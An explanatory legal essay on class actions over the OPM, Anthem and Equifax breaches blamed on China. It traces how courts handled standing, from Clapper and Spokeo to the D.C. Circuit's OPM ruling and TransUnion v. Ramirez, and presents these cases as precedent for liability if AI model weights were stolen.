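# Lawsuits over state-sponsored data breaches as precedent for liability when AI model weights are stolen

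## What was stolen from OPM, Anthem and Equifax, and who was blamed?

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them can run and alter the model. If a foreign state steals them from an AI developer (a company that trains frontier AI models and holds their weights), can people later harmed by the theft make the developer pay? The closest American cases arose from three thefts of personal records that US officials have blamed on China. They are comparable because, in each one, the people whose records were stolen sued the hacked organisation rather than the thief.

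The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) handles much of the federal government's recruitment and vetting. Anthem, based in Indianapolis, was then the country's largest health insurer by membership. Equifax is a credit reporting company in Atlanta. The details of the break-ins matter to the lawsuits because a court deciding whether a hacked organisation owes anything will want to know how easily the organisation could have kept the thief out and what the thief wanted with the records.

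### OPM, 2012 to 2015

OPM keeps the personnel files of federal employees and runs background checks for most agencies. Anyone who needs a security clearance fills in Standard Form 86, a 127-page questionnaire that covers mental health, police records, drug and alcohol use, debts, foreign travel, and the names of relatives, neighbours and close friends. Judge Amy Berman Jackson described the form in her 2017 ruling on the suits against the agency, *In re U.S. Office of Personnel Management Data Security Breach Litigation*. Her account of the facts follows the plaintiffs' allegations, which a judge must accept at that stage without deciding whether they are true.

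The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) dates the earliest trace of an intruder in OPM's network to July 2012. Investigators worked out that date from malware they found three years later. OPM first learned of a problem in March 2014, when the government's computer emergency team passed on a third party's report that data was leaving the network. The agency decided to watch the intruder to learn what the target was. During that time, the intruder copied manuals and technical documents about the systems that held the background checks.

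Krebs on Security (2016), a news site on computer crime, recounts from the House committee's full report that a second intruder, whom the committee called Hacker X2, logged in on 7 May 2014 with the credentials of KeyPoint Government Solutions, a contractor that carried out background investigations for OPM. Hacker X2 then installed malware and a back door. Three weeks later, OPM saw the first intruder loading keystroke-recording software onto its database administrators' computers. OPM removed the first intruder on 27 May in an operation it called "the Big Bang" and believed the network was clean, but Hacker X2 still had access.

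It is less clear how the intruder got the KeyPoint login. The plaintiffs alleged that in about December 2013 an unknown person obtained a KeyPoint employee's credentials and used them to take the records of tens of thousands of Homeland Security employees from KeyPoint's systems. They alleged that the stolen credentials then gave access to OPM's network for months.

Hacker X2, the second intruder, took the background-check files in July and August 2014. In December, X2 reached an Interior Department data centre that stored other OPM records and took 4.2 million personnel files. X2 then took fingerprints around 26 March 2015. OPM did not discover the intrusion until mid-April 2015, after a contractor spotted traffic to opmsecurity.org, a web address registered under the name Steve Rogers, Captain America's alter ego. By then, X2 had had access to the network for about eleven months.

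In June 2015 OPM announced that the records of 4.2 million people had been stolen. In July it added the background checks of 21.5 million people. Of these, 19.7 million had been checked themselves, and the other 1.8 million were mostly their spouses, children and other people they lived with. OPM first put the number of stolen fingerprints at 1.1 million, then corrected it to 5.6 million in September. Dark Reading reported that Jason Chaffetz, the Republican who chaired the House committee, said the files included people who had applied for a federal job in the mid-1980s, whether or not they got it. These figures may be incomplete, because OPM kept such poor logs that, according to the House report quoted in Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016), the country "will never know with complete certainty" which documents the attackers took.

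OPM looked especially bad because its own inspector general had reported serious weaknesses in its information security every year from 2007. The plaintiffs used those audits to argue that OPM knew about the weaknesses and did not act. The most important gap was that, until early 2015, OPM did not require two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity on top of a password, for people who logged in from outside. Federal agencies had long been under orders to use it, and without it a stolen password was enough to get in. The House committee concluded that the second factor would have shut out the intruder who held KeyPoint's credentials, and a later case study by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence agreed.

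The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) lists as its first finding that the breach "was preventable", though the body of the report says only that basic controls could have delayed the theft, potentially prevented it, or reduced the damage. The committee's Republican majority wrote the report, and Elijah Cummings, the senior Democrat, refused to endorse it. Federal News Network reported that he thought his colleagues had overlooked the contractors, whose security requirements he considered inadequate. Neither side disputed that the agency's own security had gaps, but they disagreed over how much of the blame belonged to firms like KeyPoint, a question that came up again in court.

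### Anthem, 2014 to 2015

The Anthem breach began on 18 February 2014, while OPM's was under way, when a user at Amerigroup, an Anthem subsidiary, opened a phishing email designed to trick the reader into running malicious files. The files gave the attacker remote control of the user's computer. The attacker then moved across the company's network, gaining stronger access rights, and eventually used at least 50 accounts and compromised at least 90 systems, including the data warehouse where Anthem kept its members' personal information. This account comes from the examiners' report attached to the *Regulatory Settlement Agreement* (2016) between Anthem and state insurance regulators.

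According to the Justice Department's *Member of Sophisticated China-Based Hacking Group Indicted for Series of Computer Intrusions* (2019), the attackers surveyed the warehouse in October and November 2014, put the data they wanted into encrypted archives, sent the archives to China on several occasions in January 2015, and then deleted their copies from Anthem's machines. The regulators date the first removals to December. Anthem discovered the intrusion on 27 January 2015 and cut off the attackers' access within three days. The attackers had had access for a little over eleven months, about as long as Hacker X2 had at OPM.

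The Anthem attacker stole records on 78.8 million people, at least 12 million of them children. The records held names, birth dates, Social Security numbers, health identification numbers, addresses, and employment and income data. That was enough to open a bank account in someone else's name, though the records lacked the personal disclosures that applicants for security clearances make on Standard Form 86. The attacker read the information in unencrypted form, according to the settlement with more than forty attorneys general that accompanies the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Civil Action Cover Sheet* (2020).

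Officials disagreed about whether Anthem had been careless. The state insurance regulators' examiners thought that the company had taken "reasonable measures" before the breach, and that its security matched or exceeded that of a typical organisation of its size and type. They acknowledged gaps that had made the breach possible, but described these as not uncommon among comparable companies. The federal health department's Office for Civil Rights was harsher. It found that Anthem had never carried out a company-wide risk analysis, and its director, Roger Severino, said that the company had "failed to implement appropriate measures for detecting hackers" (American Hospital Association, 2018).

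Both findings could be right, because the state examiners compared Anthem with its peers, while the federal office compared it with the duties in the health privacy statute. If the whole industry was lax, a company could pass the first test and fail the second. There is also some reason to discount the examiners' more favorable finding, since they did not investigate the breach independently. They reviewed work by Anthem and by Mandiant, the security firm it had hired, and did not verify the underlying data. Anthem extended two-factor authentication to all its remote access tools only after the theft. In a lawsuit, the victims would emphasize the federal findings, and Anthem would respond that the examiners had used the word "reasonable".

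### Equifax, 2017

Equifax compiles credit histories and sells them to lenders, and most of the people in its files never chose to do business with it. The attackers got in through the website where consumers dispute errors in their reports. The site ran on a version of Apache Struts, a free framework for building web applications, that had a publicly known flaw. A patch was available, but Equifax had not installed it on the site.

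Prosecutors describe the rest of the attack in the Justice Department's *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud* (2020). Once inside, the attackers collected login credentials and spent several weeks learning how Equifax had organised its databases. They ran about 9,000 queries, stored the results in temporary files, compressed and split the files, and downloaded them to computers abroad. They routed their traffic through about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries, used encrypted channels inside the network to look like ordinary activity, and wiped log files daily. The campaign lasted about three months, far shorter than the intrusions at OPM and Anthem.

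The Equifax breach was the largest of the three thefts. Prosecutors counted about 145 million American victims, nearly half the population. PropertyCasualty360's *Chinese hackers indicted in Atlanta over 2017 Equifax data breach* (2020) gives the more familiar estimate of 147 million. The attackers obtained names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and at least 10 million driver's licence numbers.

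The hackers also took property that belonged to Equifax itself. The charges include theft of trade secrets, namely the company's data compilations and database designs, which prosecutors treated as the product of years of investment. The Justice Department thus saw Equifax as a victim of economic espionage, while the people who sued it saw a negligent custodian of data, and the law allows a company to be both.

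### How firmly officials blamed China

The public record of who carried out the three thefts is uneven, though lawyers and journalists often call all of them Chinese state hacks. Attribution, meaning a public finding or official accusation that a particular state or group carried out an attack, can range from an official's remark to a criminal charge against named soldiers, and these three cases cover most of that range.

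The Equifax attribution is the firmest because it names the people, their unit and the state. In early 2020 a federal grand jury in Atlanta indicted Wu Zhiyong, Wang Qian, Xu Ke and Liu Lei, and identified all four as members of the 54th Research Institute of the People's Liberation Army, China's military. An indictment is only an accusation, and the four are presumed innocent. Equifax had announced its settlement over the breach the previous July, so the two sides negotiated without any public charge against the Chinese military to argue over.

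In May 2019 the Justice Department announced an indictment over the Anthem breach of Fujie Wang and a second person, charged as John Doe, as members of a hacking group operating in China. The announcement contains no allegation that the Chinese government directed them, and CNN (2019) noted that prosecutors accused neither of working for Chinese intelligence. CrowdStrike, a security firm on the insurance regulators' examination team, concluded "with high confidence" that it knew who the attacker was, but only "with medium confidence" that he was acting for a foreign government. On the firm's scale, medium confidence means that the information is open to different readings, or is credible but not reliable enough to justify higher confidence.

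Dave Jones, California's insurance commissioner, soon dropped that qualification. When he released the findings in January 2017, he spoke of "a significant degree of confidence" in a statement published by YubaNet (2017). Neither he nor the examiners named the government. According to Becker's Hospital Review, his spokesperson told reporters that US law enforcement had asked him not to because the investigation was still open. The examiners also noted that the unnamed government's earlier hacks had not led to personal data reaching anyone outside that government, a point that defendants in such cases would find useful.

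Of the three breaches, OPM is the one people most readily call Chinese espionage, but it has the least formal accusation behind it. In 2015 James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, called Beijing "the leading suspect", according to SecurityWeek. The Obama administration nevertheless decided not to blame China publicly, partly because it did not want to reveal its evidence, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Roll Call's *U.S. Likely Won't Publicly Blame China for OPM Hack* (2015). China's state news agency described the hack as a crime by individuals, not a state operation (Chew, *China Says It Wasn't Behind the Massive U.S. Government Hack*, Fortune, 2015).

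The 2016 House report on the OPM breaches wrote of a "foreign adversary" and judged that two hacking groups were "likely" responsible: Axiom for the breach discovered in March 2014, and Deep Panda for those discovered in April 2015. The committee based this on the malware and on methods that resembled those in other hacks linked to the same groups. Outside experts connect both groups to the Chinese state. CyberScoop observed that the committee avoided direct attribution, and CBS News that it gave little detail about who was responsible, though many accounts treat the report as having settled the matter. Officials in the next administration accused China more plainly. John Bolton, the national security adviser, indicated in September 2018 that the OPM hack was China's work. In the speech that announced the Equifax charges, *Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members*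 (2020), William Barr listed the OPM and Anthem intrusions as examples of China's "voracious appetite for the personal data of Americans". He went further in blaming China for the Anthem intrusion than his own department's indictment had.

No one appears to have been publicly charged with the OPM theft itself. The closest case is that of Yu Pingan, a Shanghai teacher whom the FBI arrested at Los Angeles airport in 2017. Yu pleaded guilty to conspiracy for supplying hackers with malware that included Sakula, a rare tool that investigators had also linked to the OPM and Anthem breaches. His conviction concerned other companies, including the chip maker Qualcomm, and prosecutors did not accuse him of taking part in either theft, according to a 2019 Reuters report carried by NDTV.

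Barr's speech partly explains why the United States charged soldiers over Equifax but nobody over OPM. He said the country does not normally prosecute foreign military or intelligence officers for work they do abroad, because it treats that work as separate from domestic crime and gathers intelligence itself. He justified the Equifax charges as an exception because the theft was indiscriminate and aimed at civilians. A government's personnel files are a much more traditional target for spies, and the officials behind the 2015 decision reportedly saw the OPM hack as traditional espionage. A spy service could use the files to identify CIA officers, for example. The CIA ran its own background checks, so a State Department employee in Beijing who was missing from OPM's records might well be a CIA officer, and the agency withdrew a number of officers from the embassy there after the breach. Barr's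 distinction is not clean, though, because OPM's files also covered job applicants, spouses and children.

If a foreign spy stole the OPM data to identify other spies, it is harder for the victims to argue that he would also use it to steal money from federal employees. The defendants had a strong incentive to make this point.

### From complaint to settlement, and what counts as precedent

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of many with similar claims. After a large breach, lawyers file complaints all over the country, and a panel of federal judges usually sends them to a single court, where the lawyers merge them. Judge Jackson ended up with two complaints. In one, 38 individuals and a union sued OPM and KeyPoint on behalf of all 21.5 million people, and in the other, three individuals and another union sued OPM's acting director. The defendant normally starts by filing a motion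 to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case before anyone gathers evidence. The judge decides the motion as if the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true. Many breach cases end there, often because the plaintiffs lack standing, the constitutional test for suing in federal court, which requires a real injury that is traceable to the defendant and that the court can remedy. If the case survives, each side has to hand over documents and let the other question its witnesses under oath. The plaintiffs then ask the judge to certify the class. They must persuade her that the members' claims have enough in common to try together and that the named plaintiffs will represent the rest fairly. Trials are rare. Far more often the two sides settle, and the judge certifies the class only for the settlement. She first reviews the terms, then has notices sent to the members so that they can claim,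 object or opt out. After a hearing, she approves the deal if she finds it fair, reasonable and adequate. Members who do not opt out lose the right to sue over the breach, even if they ignored the notice.

A ruling can be precedent because the court had to answer a question of law to reach it, and other courts can apply the answer. A federal appeals court's ruling binds the trial courts beneath it and its own later panels, while courts in other parts of the country may or may not find it persuasive. A trial judge's ruling binds no other court, and a higher court can undo it, as happened to much of Judge Jackson's decision in 2019. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on that appeal, *In re U.S. Office of Personnel Management Data Security Breach Litigation*, shows how the appeals judges used precedent. They had to decide whether the victims' injury was concrete enough, and they did so largely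 by citing their own 2017 decision about a breach at another health insurer, CareFirst. The comment criticizes this because the earlier case had established that identity theft is a concrete injury, which is not quite the same as establishing that the risk of it is. A settlement sets no precedent of this kind. It is a contract in which the parties agree on terms so that nobody has to decide who was right, and a judge who approves a class settlement decides only that the terms are fair to the class. In Anthem's agreement with the insurance regulators, as is usual, the regulators alleged no wrongdoing and the company admitted none. Lawyers in later cases can cite the sum when they negotiate, but they cannot tell a court that the law required Anthem to pay it. All three breaches ended in settlements, and no jury decided whether OPM, Anthem or Equifax had been negligent. The precedents they left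 come mostly from rulings on motions to dismiss, which establish what victims may sue over if their allegations are true.

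## Could OPM's victims sue if the thieves were spies?

They could, but only after two of three appeals judges accepted that the thieves, who had taken 21.5 million background checks, might also commit credit fraud. Judge Jackson had not accepted this when she dismissed both complaints in 2017, and her first reason for dismissing them was that she thought the victims lacked standing. The appeals court overturned much of her ruling in 2019. Both decisions depended heavily on why the thieves wanted the data, a question judges had seldom needed to ask in lawsuits over stolen credit cards.

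### What a plaintiff has to show

Standing requires an injury in fact, which means harm that is concrete, personal, and either actual or imminent. The injury must also be traceable to the defendant and something a court can remedy. In a class action, the named plaintiffs must meet this test with their own injuries. When deciding standing, the judge assumes that the plaintiffs would win the rest of the case, so the plaintiffs did not yet have to prove that OPM's security was negligent.

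Breach victims struggle most to show that their harm is "imminent", because many of them sue before anyone has misused their data. The Supreme Court set the standard in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). The plaintiffs feared that the US government would overhear their sensitive conversations with foreigners whom a statute allowed it to monitor. The Court found that they lacked standing because the harm would occur only if officials made a series of choices that judges could not predict. It held that future harm must be "certainly impending", though a footnote acknowledged that a "substantial risk" had sometimes been enough. The Court also held that people cannot create standing by spending money to protect themselves from a hypothetical harm, which matters to breach victims because they often pay for credit monitoring.

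*Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) dealt with what makes an injury "concrete". Spokeo's website, which sold information about people, had published false details about Robins's age, marriage and job. The Supreme Court held that a company's breach of a statute does not automatically injure the person the statute protects, even if Congress has given that person a right to sue. There must be real harm or a risk of it. The harm can be intangible, and judges should consider whether it resembles a harm courts have traditionally recognised and what Congress thought about it. The justices did not define "concrete" any further, "disappointing commentators everywhere", as Jackson put it.

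### Why courts had presumed that hackers want money

*Clapper* makes it hard to sue over data that has been stolen but not yet used, because the harm depends on what a stranger decides to do next. In 2015, the federal appeals court in Chicago allowed such a suit to proceed against the department store chain Neiman Marcus. Hackers' malware had exposed about 350,000 payment cards between July and October 2013, and thieves had already used 9,200 of them (Justia's summary of *Remijas v. Neiman Marcus Group, LLC*, 2015). The judges inferred that the other customers also faced a substantial risk, asking, "Why else would hackers break into a store's database" and steal private information? (Faegre Drinker, 2015). They distinguished *Clapper* because the plaintiffs there merely suspected that the government had intercepted their communications, while Neiman Marcus's customers knew that hackers had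 attacked the store (KMK Law, *Consumer Data Breach Class Action*).

The presumption makes sense for card numbers, which are of little use to anyone but a fraudster. It is less obviously right for other kinds of data, but in 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington extended it to a breach at the health insurer CareFirst, in *Attias v. CareFirst*. The court reversed a trial judge who had found the customers' fears too speculative, and held that a substantial risk existed "simply by virtue of the hack and the nature of the data". It read the complaint as alleging that the thieves had taken Social Security and credit card numbers.

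The appeals court had misunderstood what was stolen. In *Attias v. Carefirst, Inc* (2023), a later ruling in the same case, the trial judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described the stolen database as holding names, birth dates, email addresses, usernames and subscriber numbers, but no Social Security numbers or financial information. The misunderstanding may not have changed the result, because the appeals judges also thought that a thief could use the more limited data to get medical care in a customer's name. Still, the case is a warning against treating a ruling on standing as proof of what was stolen, since the court let the customers sue based on a description of the theft that turned out to be wrong.

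### Why Judge Jackson refused the presumption

The appeals court decided CareFirst while the motions to dismiss the OPM suits were pending. The decision bound Judge Jackson, who asked both sides for further written argument about it. The plaintiffs told her that their case was just like CareFirst, but she disagreed. She thought the CareFirst judges had relied on a "slender thread", the assumption that one could tell what the thieves meant to do with the data, and that no one could assume this about the OPM thieves.

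Jackson began with the stolen forms. The questionnaire for non-sensitive jobs contains no questions about money, apart from the names of employers. In Standard Form 86, the one for security clearances, questions about personal finances start only on page 63. Applicants have to give account numbers in only two places, both about bad debts such as defaulted loans and cancelled cards, and a thief could do little with a cancelled card. None of the plaintiffs who reported fraud on a card or account alleged that they had given OPM that number. Jackson accepted that the thieves had the "building blocks" of some forms of identity theft, because they had Social Security numbers with names, birth dates and addresses. But she thought criminals would have to get the remaining information some other way, and that under *Clapper* a court could not predict such a chain of independent decisions.

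Jackson also considered who the thieves were. In 13 of the original complaints, plaintiffs had pointed to reports that the Chinese government was responsible. When the lawyers merged the lawsuits, they left China out and alleged only that the hackers wanted the data for some "improper use". Jackson considered China's possible role anyway, citing the earlier complaints, the House committee's report, press coverage and the remarks of officials such as Clapper. She did not find that China was responsible, and wrote that such a finding was beyond the scope of the proceeding at that point. But she refused to presume an ordinary criminal motive when so much of the public record, some of it cited by the plaintiffs, suggested a different one.

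The frauds that plaintiffs had already suffered did not change Jackson's mind. Twenty plaintiffs reported some misuse of their identity or accounts. Ryan Lozar, for example, learned that someone had opened a PayPal account in his name and received a $1,000 cash advance, and that someone had bought $3,500 of goods through a Best Buy account. Kimberly Winsor found unauthorised purchases in Texas on her debit card, and heard that someone in California had used her eight-year-old son's Social Security number. Jackson was inclined to think that fraud counts as an injury for standing only if it leaves the victim out of pocket. She knew that other judges in her court disagreed, and thought the appeals court might side with them.

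Under her standard, only two plaintiffs had alleged an injury in fact. One had paid a law firm about $198 to close fraudulent accounts and clean up her credit report, plus about $50 for copies of the report. The other had bought credit repair services.

Even those two lost, because they could not trace the fraud to OPM or KeyPoint. They alleged only that fraud followed the breach. Jackson wanted some further connection and found none in the incidents as a group, which included false tax returns, a stray debit card charge, a new mobile phone account and a cancelled utility account, in different places and at different times. This would have been a strange set of crimes for Chinese spies to commit, and ordinary criminals could have got the data from some other breach.

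Jackson's statistics on this point vary in quality. She quoted an earlier ruling's estimate that about 3.3 percent of the population experience some form of identity theft, a figure that one of the appeals judges later took to be annual. At that rate, about 700,000 of OPM's 21.5 million victims would suffer identity theft in a year even without a breach, so a few examples are weak evidence. But she also calculated that 20 victims out of 21.5 million is 0.00009 percent, which is meaningless because the 20 came from a small group of named plaintiffs and nobody had counted the frauds among the millions of others in the class.

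The district judge called standing "a very close and difficult question". In case she was wrong about standing, she gave other reasons for dismissal, including KeyPoint's immunity as a government contractor and the Privacy Act's requirement of financial loss.

### Why the appeals court let them sue

In June 2019, a D.C. Circuit panel of David Tatel, Patricia Millett and Stephen Williams revived most of the case on appeal, Courthouse News reported in *DC Circuit Revives Lawsuit Over Agency Data Breach*. Williams dissented on whether most of the individual victims had standing.

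Tatel and Millett needed only one of the alleged injuries, and they settled on one that all the individual plaintiffs shared, the risk of future identity theft, as Sobel (2019) explains in *D.C. Circuit Rules That OPM Breach Victims Have Standing to Sue*. They reasoned mainly from the kind of data stolen. Birth dates and fingerprints, unlike card numbers, can't be replaced. A criminal can also open an account or file a false tax return in someone else's name without the victim's existing card number, so it hardly mattered that the forms contained so few card numbers. This is a good answer to the part of Jackson's ruling about the forms. Some plaintiffs had reported these kinds of fraud, which the majority took as a sign of what the others could expect.

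OPM relied on two earlier cases that victims had lost. In one, a laptop with patients' records had disappeared from a veterans' hospital. In the other, a hacker had got into a payroll company's system, but it was unclear whether he had read or copied anything. The majority thought both cases were different because nobody in them had alleged that the thief was after the data or had misused it. The majority also thought that less than two years without a clear wave of fraud did not mean everyone was safe, since the hackers had been patient.

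Because the majority found a substantial risk, it also counted the money victims had reasonably spent to guard against that risk as an injury. *Clapper* excludes such spending only when the danger is hypothetical. One plaintiff, Kelly Flynn, bought credit monitoring in July 2015. The free service for people affected by the breaches announced that June did not start until September. Damages could repay costs like hers, so a court could remedy the injury at least in part.

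The majority then criticised Jackson for bringing China into the case. She had some legal basis for doing so, since a judge deciding whether she has the power to hear a case may look at material outside the complaint. But OPM and KeyPoint had not disputed the plaintiffs' factual allegations. The majority held that a judge in that situation must draw every reasonable inference in the plaintiffs' favour, and may not do her own research into the culprit and then draw inferences for the defendants.

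The two judges in the majority also considered what would follow if the hackers did work for a foreign government. They thought it "just as plausible" that identity theft was at least one of the aims, because espionage and identity theft "are not mutually exclusive". Without this reasoning, the ruling would be of little use to victims in a case where the attribution is firm and the plaintiffs themselves allege it. *When a Cyberattack Might Be Espionage* (2019), by the law firm Caplin & Drysdale, therefore singled out the decision as particularly relevant to attacks that foreign governments may have sponsored.

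The majority made traceability easier to show by asking whether the risk of future fraud came from this breach. Jackson had asked whether the frauds that people had already suffered came from it, which is hard to show. At this stage, it was enough that the plaintiffs alleged that OPM had ignored its inspector general's warnings and that KeyPoint had failed to protect the login the hackers used. Some victims may also have lost their data in other breaches, but the defendants could raise that later, when the court considered causation and damages.

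### Why Judge Williams thought espionage the obvious explanation

Williams would have upheld most of Jackson's ruling on standing. He opened his dissent by asking why sophisticated intruders would spend months extracting background investigation files. He wrote that a criminal gang could theoretically have wanted to sell the files to people who would cheat victims like Travis Arnold out of "approximately $125", but he thought foreign spies were a far more likely explanation.

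Williams supported this argument with two Supreme Court decisions about what a complaint must contain, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009). Under these decisions, plaintiffs must allege facts that make their claim plausible, not just facts that are consistent with it. In *Twombly*, companies had behaved in similar ways, but that alone did not suggest a conspiracy because each might have acted independently. If there is an "obvious alternative explanation", plaintiffs must allege something that counts against it, and Williams thought the OPM plaintiffs had not.

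Sobel points out that Williams focused on the hackers' target, while Jackson had focused on their identity. Williams's argument was harder to dismiss because it didn't depend on news reports about China. He could infer espionage from the plaintiffs' own description of a long, covert attack on a government system that held security clearance files.

The majority replied that the hackers could have had both motives. Williams accepted that this was conceivable but thought it "fanciful", and he treated evidence of espionage as evidence against identity theft. He argued that a foreign government running a risky and possibly expensive operation would hardly care about the small sums to be made from false tax returns. It would also have a strong reason to forbid its agents to commit fraud or sell the data, because fraud would alert the victims, who might then change the details that made the files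 valuable.

He thought the passage of time supported him. With 21.5 million victims, an unusual rate or pattern of fraud should have been easy to spot, and almost two years after the first major theft the plaintiffs had not alleged one. Some of them had probably also had their homes broken into since the breach, he observed, but this did not mean that the hackers were planning burglaries. He would have made an exception for people who bought protection soon after the news came out, when it was still reasonable to fear fraud. (The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment describes the exception as covering people who had already suffered theft, which is not what Williams wrote.)

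Williams's guess about what a spy agency would do with the OPM files seems more convincing than the majority's. But he explained only what a government would want, and an individual hacker with access to a copy of the files might want something else. At the motion to dismiss, the majority only had to find it plausible that a hacker had used the files for their own purposes.

The Harvard comment, *In re U.S. Office of Personnel Management Data Security Breach Litigation*, criticises the majority for inferring that the hackers had both the ability and the intention to commit fraud, because *Clapper* discourages judges from speculating about the decisions of independent people. It likens the majority's reasoning to that of the *Clapper* dissent. It also describes the majority as inferring that the hackers were not engaged in espionage, but this overstates the inference, since the two judges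 allowed for both espionage and fraud as motives.

The basic criticism is fair, but Jackson and Williams were guessing about the hackers too. If judges may not guess in either direction, the plaintiffs lose, because they must establish standing. The Harvard comment recognises that, on a strict reading, *Clapper* seems to rule out claims based on the risk of fraud in every data breach case, even though the Supreme Court also wrote that a substantial risk can be enough.

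### What a spy's theft does to the victims

The individual victims' standing rested on the risk of ordinary identity theft, so the clearer it was that a state had stolen their files for intelligence purposes, the weaker their standing became. A federal employee whose mental health history might be in the hands of a foreign intelligence service did better in court by citing credit card applications. Leaving China out of the merged complaint therefore helped the victims, whatever their lawyers' reasons. On appeal, OPM argued that its attackers were too "sophisticated" to have the usual motives of people who hack commercial databases, although the US government had declined to accuse China officially.

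The majority only partly solved this problem. They wrote that the hackers' intent became "markedly less important" because several victims had already reported fraud. If a state stole similar records and no victim could point to any fraud, later plaintiffs couldn't rely on that part of the reasoning. The majority also conceded that two years without any misuse might defeat an ordinary data breach claim.

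Spies can seriously harm the people whose records they steal. Williams mentioned extortion, surveillance and attempts to recruit people as agents. Several plaintiffs feared for their safety or their careers. Maryann Hibbs, a nurse at the Veterans Health Administration for about 23 years, worried about her own and her family's safety. Myrna Brown, who had filled in the clearance form for a job at the Commerce Department, feared for relatives in the military and for her chances of future federal work. Robert Slater, a soldier, thought the theft might keep him from getting a higher clearance, or a job with a contractor after he left the Army.

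Jackson held that none of this was an injury in fact. On physical safety, she found nothing in the complaint suggesting that an attack was imminent or that the breach had made one significantly more likely. One plaintiff was married to a man who prosecuted drug cartels and had already been the target of an assassination attempt, but Jackson attributed that danger to his work. She gave no separate reasons for rejecting the fears about careers. She did accept that the breach might affect national security in ways that could compromise some of the people involved.

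The case of one anonymous plaintiff shows how narrow the test can be. The FBI had told her that the Islamic State had acquired her personal information, and she feared for her family. She had also paid a law firm roughly $250 to deal with fraudulent accounts. Jackson found that she had alleged an injury, but based that finding on the legal bill rather than on her fear.

The appeals judges did not decide whether fears about safety or careers could establish standing, because the risk of identity theft already had. A future plaintiff who relied on such fears would have to overcome *Clapper*, whose plaintiffs expected an intelligence service to spy on them. OPM's victims had one advantage over them, because somebody had certainly taken the victims' files. But a foreign service would probably take a close interest in only a small fraction of 21.5 million people, and the victims would have trouble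 showing which ones.

The plaintiffs could avoid the problem of motive if the theft itself counted as the injury. One of their lawyers argued at the 2016 hearing that the harm was complete as soon as the data left OPM, no matter whether a spy or a fraudster had it. Jackson thought there was a compelling argument for such a rule, but she noted that she was "not writing a law review article" and that neither the Supreme Court nor her own appeals court had adopted it. She also objected that it would reduce all three parts of standing to a single allegation, "my data was involved". The Harvard comment suggests that the loss of privacy might fit the Supreme Court's requirements for an injury better than the risk of fraud does.

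The National Treasury Employees Union, which sued OPM separately, had some success with this idea. It claimed that the theft had violated its members' constitutional right to keep their information private. All three appeals judges agreed that losing that privacy would be an injury, which gave the members standing, but only because a court deciding standing has to assume that the plaintiffs are right about the law. The judges then declined to recognise a constitutional right of this kind against a theft by outsiders, Courthouse News reported, and the union lost.

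CareFirst's customers later relied on another injury, breach of contract, which does not depend on what the thief wanted. The trial judge at first refused to certify a class, and in 2023 he applied the Supreme Court's newer standing decision, *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, to the question of class members who had not been injured (Inside Class Actions' *D.D.C.'s Application of TransUnion Echoes the Importance of Actual Injury* (2023)). A year later he held that CareFirst's alleged breach of contract was a concrete injury to every customer, and let more than a million people sue as a class. They may recover only nominal damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *CareFirst Members Win Class Status in Suit Over 2014 Data Breach* (2024).

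## Who can sue over a data breach since TransUnion v. Ramirez?

Victims of the OPM breach were able to sue because they faced a risk of future identity theft. In June 2021, two years after their appeal, the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion* that a risk of future harm does not by itself entitle anyone to damages in federal court. That case concerned false records, not a hack, and judges have since disagreed about how to apply it to data breaches.

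### False terrorist alerts on 8,185 credit files

In 2002 TransUnion, a credit reporting agency that competes with Equifax, began selling businesses a service that warned them if a customer might be on the Treasury Department's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only first and last names, so it flagged many people who merely shared a name with someone on the list. One of them, Sergio Ramirez, tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, in February 2011. A salesman refused to sell it to him because his name was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought the car in her name, and Ramirez later cancelled a trip to Mexico.

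Ramirez sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to follow reasonable procedures to keep their reports accurate. For wilful violations, the Act lets consumers claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving a loss. Ramirez represented a class of 8,185 people with alerts in their files. Both sides agreed that during the seven months the class covered, TransUnion sent potential creditors reports on 1,853 members, including Ramirez, but not on the other 6,332. A jury awarded each member about $7,300, more than $60 million in total, and an appeals court cut the total to about $40 million.

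In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that only the 1,853 class members whose credit reports TransUnion had sent to businesses had standing to claim damages for the inaccurate files. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion applied the test from *Spokeo*, which compares an intangible harm with harms courts have traditionally recognised. Under that test, telling a car dealer that a customer may be a terrorist resembles defamation. The resemblance does not have to be exact, so it did not matter that TransUnion's alerts described people only as a "potential match".

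Nobody outside TransUnion had seen the alerts on the other 6,332 people. Kavanaugh compared them to someone insulted in a letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. He borrowed part of this reasoning from an earlier opinion by David Tatel, one of the two appeals judges who let OPM's victims sue.

The 6,332 class members also argued that TransUnion could have sent out their reports at any moment. Kavanaugh answered that an imminent and substantial risk of future harm can justify an injunction, a court order to prevent the harm, but that the risk alone does not justify damages. In his example, a woman driving home ahead of a reckless driver can sue him for damages if he crashes into her, but not if she gets home safely. He added that the risk to the 6,332 was too speculative in any case, and that there was no evidence they had known about the alerts.

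Breach victims have relied on a possible exception in Kavanaugh's majority opinion. He called it a "persuasive argument" that risk alone cannot support damages, at least unless exposure to the risk causes a separate concrete harm. A footnote gives the example of emotional harm from knowing about a risk, but the majority took no position on whether that would be enough. The 6,332 class members could not use this exception because they had not shown that they knew about the risk. Breach victims usually do know, because the hacked company notifies them.

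Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by the Court's three liberal justices. He argued that founding-era courts let people sue over a violation of their private rights without proving damage, and that Congress may create new rights of this kind. He pointed out that, even if risk had to be measured, TransUnion had sent out alerts on nearly a quarter of the class in only seven months, and he asked what percentage would be high enough. In a separate dissent, Justice Elena Kagan asked why it was speculative that a company that sells credit reports would sell one.

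### Is a stolen file like a letter in a drawer?

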